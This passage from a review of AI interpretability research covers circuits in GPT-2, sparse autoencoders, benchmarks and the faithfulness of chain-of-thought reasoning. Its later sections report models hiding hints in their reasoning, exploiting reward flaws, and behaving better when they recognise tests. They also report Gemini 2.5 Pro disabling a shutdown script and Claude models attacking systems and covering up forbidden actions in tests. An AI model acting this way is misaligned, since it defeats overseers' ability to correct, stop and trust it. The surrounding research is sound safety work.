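The third use describes who wrote a paper rather than its methods. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote a popular guide to the area in 2022. In it, he classed activation patching, which replaces a value inside a network with the value from another input, as mechanistic, but he classed the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

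An older community already studied how language models work internally. It had held a workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and a leading conference on language technology gave it a separate track in 2020. Sarah Wiegreffe, who had taken part in the dispute over attention, belonged to this community. The newcomers mostly came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many feared that advanced AI could destroy humanity and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some of their colleagues in AI safety opposed publishing at all, because they thought it would speed up dangerous research.

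The newcomers also had their own funding. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. The acknowledgments of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) list support for two of its authors from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and for a third from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

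When mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, members of the older community complained that they were rediscovering known results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. The reading lists in popular tutorials started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss the earlier debates about attention, single neurons and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations.

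Nanda's guide defended the separation on the grounds that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse missing citations. A better reason, reported by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) in *Unboxing the Black Box*, is that mechanistic researchers thought their more detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. An early mechanistic finding supports this. If a model reads "ABABA", it can predict "B" using two attention heads, parts of the network that copy information from one position in the text to another. One head records which token came before each token, and the other uses those records to find what followed "A" last time. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize the newcomers, agree that this went beyond earlier work, which had mostly described heads one at a time.

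The two groups have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, including David Bau, who had argued in 2017 against relying on tests alone. Publishing habits still differ. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's researchers ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

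### A causal account of the computation

Philosophers of science describe the kind of explanation these researchers want as "explaining why by explaining how". Rabiza (2026) uses the phrase in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* to connect this research with biology. A biologist explains a heartbeat by identifying the parts of the heart, what each part does and how they work together. A mechanistic explanation of a neural network should explain an output in the same way.

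Feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box and score its input features. A mechanistic researcher also has to name the internal parts that matter, state what each one computes, and show by experiment that changing a part changes the output in the expected way. These experiments are much easier on a neural network than on a brain, because researchers can record every value in the network and alter any of them.

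The strictest version of the standard requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from input to output. It would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the pair of attention heads that continue "ABABA", since nobody had explained how the model recognises that the text repeats.

### How GPT-2 picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to meet something like the full standard. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to get this answer is to list the names so far, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

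GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the two names' scores before the model turns scores into probabilities. The average gap was 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. To find out which of the 144 heads matter, the researchers switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. An average preserves the information that a position holds a name, but not which name. Setting the outputs to zero could have done damage that has nothing to do with names, because later parts of the network may depend on the heads' usual outputs.

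They also needed to know which heads influence which. For this they developed path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the outputs of its heads.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three random names, and record them again.
3. Run the original sentence once more, but send one head's output from the second run to a chosen target, such as the final scores, leaving the other heads' outputs as they were.
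4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

The researchers worked backwards from the final scores, finding first the heads that affect the scores directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads that in outline follows the simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this information to steer a group called name movers away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. To check that they copy, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

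When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Two more heads in the circuit lower the model's confidence in the right answer.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, and C the circuit, which they run by switching off every head outside it. The first test, faithfulness, asks whether this number is small:

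|F(M) − F(C)|

It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit on its own achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half the story. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that can each find the name. Either one alone would be faithful. The completeness test therefore switches off the same set of heads K in both the circuit and the whole model, and compares what remains:

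|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this difference should be small for every K. In the example with two circuits, switching off the whole first circuit removes the entire proposed explanation, but the model still works using the second.

There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so the researchers tested ten random sets, each type of head in turn, and sets found by a program that searched for the worst cases. The circuit did well on the first two kinds of set but badly on the third, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model therefore uses something that the circuit leaves out. Nobody knew what it was, because the worst-case sets mixed different types of head in no obvious pattern.

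The minimality test looks for parts that don't belong. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Every head passed, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The researchers also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so a researcher who tested only faithfulness would have chosen this worse explanation. Tests with random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

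Their "faithfulness" is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. It measures whether the circuit gives the same answers as the model, much as Craven and Shavlik measured whether a tree gave the same answers as a network. For that reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls it behavioural faithfulness. The evidence that the heads do what the explanation claims comes mainly from the path patching and the experiments on individual heads.

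A good explanation should also predict something new. If the model works by crossing out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John, so the extra length was not the cause. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

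A larger gap is that the circuit explains how the attention heads work together but not what GPT-2's MLPs do. These layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Wang and colleagues left them running while studying the circuit. When they switched off all the MLPs except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Splitting activations into features

Circuits made of neurons are harder to read than circuits made of heads, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common theory, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are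 present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those concepts. It is a small network that takes the list of activations x from one layer of the model and rebuilds it as a sum

x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a fixed combination of neurons, called a feature, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding, and the second penalises activity, so the program learns to use few features at a time.

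In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and three features: Korean text is (1, 0), citations are (0, 1) and web requests are (0.7, 0.7). If the activations are (2.1, 2.1), the autoencoder could rebuild them exactly from Korean text and citations at a strength of 2.1 each, for a total activity of 4.2, or from web requests alone at a strength of 3. The second option has the smaller penalty, so the autoencoder represents the activations as a web request. Its training does not test whether the model itself treats them that way.

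In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Researchers later trained autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Tens of thousands of features are too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. One model is given passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. In a test called fuzzing, a model gets that description and several passages with some words marked, and judges in which passages the marked words activate the feature. If it does well, the feature counts as interpretable. The test resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's simple tasks for people, but a model does it instead, which makes it a proxy. It checks whether the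 description fits the texts where the feature is active, but not whether the model being explained uses the feature for anything.

### The random network again

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 sanity check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and randomized models, and ran the fuzzing test on 100 features from each autoencoder.

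In many settings, and especially for the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. A random network can't produce sensible text, yet the autoencoder still found features in it that a language model could describe. In a control version, each token received new random numbers every time it occurred, and scores fell close to chance. The scores therefore seem to depend on regularities in the text that remain after it passes through a random network. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the older community had met the same problem years before, when some probes appeared to get more information from random representations than from trained ones.

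Heap and colleagues did find that features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. The researchers added that autoencoders may well capture real computation in trained models, and that a random network also computes something, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about saliency maps. But a high fuzzing score alone does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

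In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. They either fixed those parts at random values or kept them close to random values during training, then compared these autoencoders with fully trained ones on standard measures.

| Measure (higher is better) | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
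| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these baselines was only partly random, because it let each feature rotate by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, that leaves a lot of room to learn, so this baseline's good scores don't show that random features are as good as learned ones.

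Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked whether four types of autoencoder found them. Three of the types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can thus rebuild its input fairly well from the wrong features. The experiment assumes that real activations are sums of separate features, the assumption most favourable to the method.

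### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit passes its tests, other circuits may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A person could compute this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

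The researchers found 85 different circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations, giving 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and searching the network for places that behaved like the procedures' steps. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

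Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one.

Breiman had observed that many models can fit the same data. Having many explanations that fit the same model is a worse problem for anyone who wants to know what the model is doing. It arose partly because the tests were lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, but Wang's completeness test would reject some of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggested stricter tests like Wang's, which would require researchers to justify leaving parts out. They doubted that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since needing one more neuron doesn't make an explanation wrong.

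They also considered whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same model. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care that others would work equally well. But someone who wants to know whether a model reached a decision by a forbidden route does care, because two explanations that give the same outputs could describe different routes.

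Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a more reassuring reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens and ran an automatic search for circuits 75 times, on common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. They concluded that the search was picking different subsets of one redundant mechanism. To show that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

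This weakens the most alarming interpretation of Méloux's result, at least for copying. It doesn't justify calling a circuit *the* circuit for a task, a practice that Makou and colleagues also reject. They found that the common way of scoring circuits inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected part, not only the connections that the search chose.

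Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a popular kind of demonstration, in which researchers change a small group of neurons and the model's answer changes. Yavuz used small models from three families and questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the values of 12 chosen neurons with those from the simpler question about the main character usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while replacing those of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference. This was true of three of the ten questions where the full group reversed it in one model, seven of ten in another and seven of eight in the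 third.

A separate experiment by Yavuz shows how a promising result can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and there was no evidence that they held information about the particular city.

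### A common benchmark

Until 2025, mechanistic researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with four tasks, including Wang's sentences, simple arithmetic and school science questions. Wiegreffe, Belinkov and Bau co-wrote it, so it also brought the two communities together.

One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. For a circuit C in a network N, it calculates

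f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with every part switched off. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the whole network. Since almost any method does well if it may keep most of the network, the benchmark measures f at many circuit sizes and averages the distance from 1. On Wang's task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75, where 0 is perfect, and several methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. The best method overall was based on Integrated Gradients, so a technique from the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to get away from turned out to be useful for finding circuits.

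The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, the same idea as the handmade models in XAI-Units. On this model, the best method scored 0.81 at telling the circuit's connections from the others, where guessing gives 0.5.

The other half tests whether researchers can find a particular idea inside a model. Suppose someone claims that two of a model's activations record whether to carry a one. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If the claim is right, copying those two activations from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

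Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary neurons at locating the answer to science questions in the model Gemma 2. Swapping autoencoder features produced the predicted result 70% of the time on average, compared with 82% for neurons and 88% for a method that learns its features from the hypothesis being tested. On addition, the hypothesis-based method reached only 65% even in the best layer of Llama 3.1. Either it failed to find where the model carries the one, or the model doesn't add by carrying.

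Mueller and colleagues still saw the results as evidence of progress, because the benchmark clearly separated good methods from bad ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported further improvements on both halves of the benchmark in a competition. Combining several methods helped in finding circuits, as did dropping parts whose effect varied between examples. Such scores are a better basis for comparing methods than taste, but most of them still measure how well an explanation reproduces a model's behaviour under chosen changes, and Méloux's work on small networks showed that many different explanations can do that. Some researchers have since set more practical goals, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as already more promising.

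### Can a model's own reasoning explain its answer?

A language model asked to reason step by step writes out a chain of thought and then an answer. No special tools are needed to examine the steps, and they read like an explanation, which makes them highly plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. To test whether they are also faithful, researchers changed something in the prompt that should not matter and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned its influence.

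Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether written reasoning reveals what influenced a model's answer, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In one version, the researchers reordered the options in a few worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), and the models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another, the prompt had no examples but suggested an answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the run of (A) answers, the model correctly connected the phrase with the 18-yard box in football. With it, the model wrote that the phrase probably belonged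 to American football or golf, and answered that the sentence was implausible.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude's chains mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's 39%. The unfaithful chains were usually longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

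Researchers at Anthropic tried to make a model's written reasoning more faithful by training it on harder problems, where reasoning should be more useful. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% and 20% on two sets of questions. They also trained models in six artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

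Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the test has an important limit because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for the model to do without written steps, more of the real computation has to pass through the text. Someone monitoring a model for a complicated plan may therefore learn more from its reasoning than these percentages suggest. The results still show that a reason's absence from the text is poor evidence that it played no part.

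In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model. They objected that a language model does many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought lists steps one after another, so the text may leave out most of what produced the answer. Models also sometimes make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer, which suggests that the answer didn't depend on that step. Barez and colleagues recommended treating a chain of thought as a claim to be tested, for example by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes, as DeYoung's measures did with the words of a film review.

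### Understanding a model by talking to it

Been Kim, who had organised the first workshop in 2016, proposed another use for a model's ability to explain. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues (2025) wanted models to help people understand them through conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and adjust its explanations, like a teacher whose success depends on what the student learns. Kim and colleagues hoped this would let people learn concepts that only models have so far.

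Here the model takes part in the explaining, whereas earlier methods treat it as an object for researchers to inspect. This comes closer to how people explain things to each other. Miller found that they fit explanations to their listener, which LIME or a circuit diagram can't do. The approach also revives Michie's ultra-strong criterion from 1988, which required a program to teach people what it had learned.

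The proposal gives up the fixed explanation that most earlier standards assumed anybody could examine. Each user's questions shape what the model tells them, so two people may get different explanations. Researchers can't easily repeat the experiment or tell whether a user learned because the explanation was good or because the user was a good student. Kim and colleagues discussed this problem and suggested proxy goals. They also accepted that conversation would be less complete than inspection, and less suitable where the stakes are high and the model might be deceiving its users.

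That last condition is hard to check from the conversation alone. The models in Chen's experiments may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but they still left out what had changed their answers. A model that teaches patiently could make the same omission more convincing. One safeguard is to ask users, after the conversation, to predict what the model will do in cases they didn't discuss, as Hase and Bansal did with their students. A user who has learned only a persuasive story should predict no better than someone who never had the conversation.

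## Usefulness as the standard, 2023–2026

Around 2025, many interpretability researchers began to judge explanations by whether they helped people with practical tasks, such as repairing a model or catching it misbehaving, and not just with predicting what it would do. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for tests with real users and real tasks in 2017, and DARPA had wanted to know whether explanations improved people's work. The later researchers also compared explanations with simpler tools, including some that explain nothing.

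### Actionable interpretability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) calls research actionable if its findings about a model guide actions that have a purpose outside interpretability. It defines an action as a decision that people would not have made without the finding. Deleting mislabelled training examples because an explanation pointed to them would count, but drawing a clearer diagram of the network would not.

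They rate research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action achieves something. Wang's circuit for choosing names rates low on both because it came with no proposed use. Methods that edit a fact stored in a language model rate high on both. So does a project that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

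The pneumonia model does not fit these scales well. Redrawing the asthma graph is a fully specified action, but a hospital could validate the change only by withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients. An explanation can therefore score poorly on validation because the outcome is dangerous to test, which is often why people want an explanation.

Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability as evidence of a problem. For 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. This is weak evidence, since the workshop's subject made the complaint more likely and a single reviewer was enough to count a paper. But people who submitted there were presumably trying to be useful, so the share could be higher elsewhere.

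Orgad and her co-authors mainly blame incentives. Reviewers accept a new method without asking for an application, and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Researchers also compare interpretability methods only with one another, which the paper calls "grading on a curve". It proposes comparing them with ordinary tools such as prompting, and checking that an intervention works on other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact. For explanations meant for people, the main test is whether those people make better decisions.

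### When a prompt works better

*AxBench* applies this kind of test to steering, which means changing a language model's behaviour by changing its activations. In the simplest version, a program adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations h of one layer:

h′ = h + αw

Here w is a direction that supposedly represents a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and α sets the strength. If w does represent the bridge and α is large enough, the model should mention the bridge in its answers.

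Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model with 500 concepts, which they took from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples that contained it. The researchers then gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the best strength and five for the test. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

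3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a fluent speech about the bridge that ignores the question gets nothing. In a separate test, the methods had to detect whether a text contained the concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT: training a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | – |
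| LoRA: training a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1: one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest by far, although its average was less than half the maximum. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature made it much better at detecting a concept but slightly worse at steering. Probes detected concepts about as well as any other method but could hardly steer at all. A researcher can therefore find where a model registers a concept without finding how to control it.

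Wu and colleagues warn that the autoencoders' poor results partly reflect their automatically generated labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure and got close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This suggests that the features are better than the earlier results implied, but it is weaker evidence that they are worth using, because LoRA had scored well below prompting.

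The result is also little evidence about whether the features accurately describe the model. A prompt can make a model mention the bridge without explaining how the model works, and a correct account of a mechanism may not provide a convenient way to adjust it. According to Orgad's paper, the second-place method, LoReFT, grew out of interpretability findings, although the benchmark counts it as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

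### 617 papers and 34 practitioners

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked for the same problem across the literature. They searched the 2023 and 2024 papers of three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the 617 papers mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

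According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Most (56%) claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. The researchers concluded that the field had been building methods before deciding what the methods were for.

These figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Errors distort the counts of rare features most. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, that would account for about 27 of the roughly 68 it found. The model also recorded what papers claimed, so the 56% includes papers with bad tests of faithfulness. The count left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies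 are more common.

The 11% is lower than the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found in their 2023 review. The two reviews covered different sets of papers, and Nauta's team read theirs themselves instead of relying on a language model for the answers, so the difference doesn't show that researchers had lost interest in users. Both figures are far above the 0.7% from Suh's database search.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Participants could name several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations, although people had argued for years over a legal right to explanation.

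Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Ten cited rigorous research. Fifteen checked the explanations against expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness, and four ran user studies. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, while 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The explanations may have helped, since someone can use a rough hint to find the right part of a dataset. But the group is small, people who like these tools may have been more willing to answer, and Kaur's data scientists had also felt confident about charts they misread.

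### Two laboratories change course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported how the method performed on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The data also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

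The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on similar test examples, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well there, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidents of the training data than a linear probe, which can use every number in a layer. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

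The autoencoder did help the DeepMind team find a fault in its own data, where harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such faults about as well. Some of the DeepMind team also co-wrote that study, so it is not wholly independent, whereas *AxBench* came mainly from Stanford.

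Smith and colleagues cut back their work on autoencoders, and in December 2025 Nanda's team described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. It had previously measured how accurately its autoencoders rebuilt activations, but in hindsight could not tell how useful a given improvement was.

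When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a method simpler than autoencoders, which did no better on this task.

In another case, the DeepMind team used no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, and the model always complied. This follows Barez's advice to treat written reasoning as a claim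 to test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that such work is no longer really mechanistic interpretability, and recommends trying easy methods first.

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team was also moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. The team would focus on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some new basic research. A main reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the easy method of reading their written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

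Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehave. Claude models have attacked real people's systems in tests and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was responding to when it did so. DeepMind's team changed course because its tools had disappointed it, while Anthropic did so because it had urgent questions that it could no longer answer by reading a model's output.

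### The case for curiosity

David Bau, who had argued in 2017 that tests alone were not enough, defended curiosity-driven research in late 2025. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argued that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar point, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

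Orgad's own examples support Bau. Researchers used the pair of attention heads that continue "ABABA" to explain how a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt, and that explanation influenced the design of Mamba, a later kind of language model that does not rely on attention. Anyone who had demanded an immediate application would have rated the work poorly.

Neither group of pragmatists wants to stop such research. Nanda's team thinks some of the field should do it, but that too many researchers already prefer it because they enjoy it. The team suggests exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task the finding helps with. This would catch some dead ends early, though the Mamba example suggests two weeks is sometimes far too short.

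A different objection is that the laboratories gave up on full understanding too soon. Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Chris Olah on the original circuits research and is now at Goodfire, argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. According to Cammarata, most neurons have one understandable function, and those that look jumbled have often extended it to related inputs. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

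Cammarata supports this with preliminary counts from the language model Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of the cases examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, and cautions that the exact figures depend on what counts as a single job.

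If this is right, the failures of autoencoders are weak evidence about whether people can understand networks, because the autoencoders were trying to untangle something that wasn't tangled. It would also be consistent with the benchmark in which swapping ordinary neurons worked better than swapping autoencoder features. But being able to describe a neuron doesn't establish its role, and Heap's random networks also produced features with convincing descriptions. In a pseudonymous forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the findings hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs.

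### Verification or causal models

Afroogh and colleagues want to abandon post-hoc explanation as a way to earn users' trust. They argue, much as Rudin did in 2018, that nobody can rely on a separate explanation of a black box to be faithful. This time, the people making the argument included several who had helped to build the field, among them Kush Varshney, who co-organised the first workshop in 2016, and Amit Dhurandhar, who proposed δ-interpretability.

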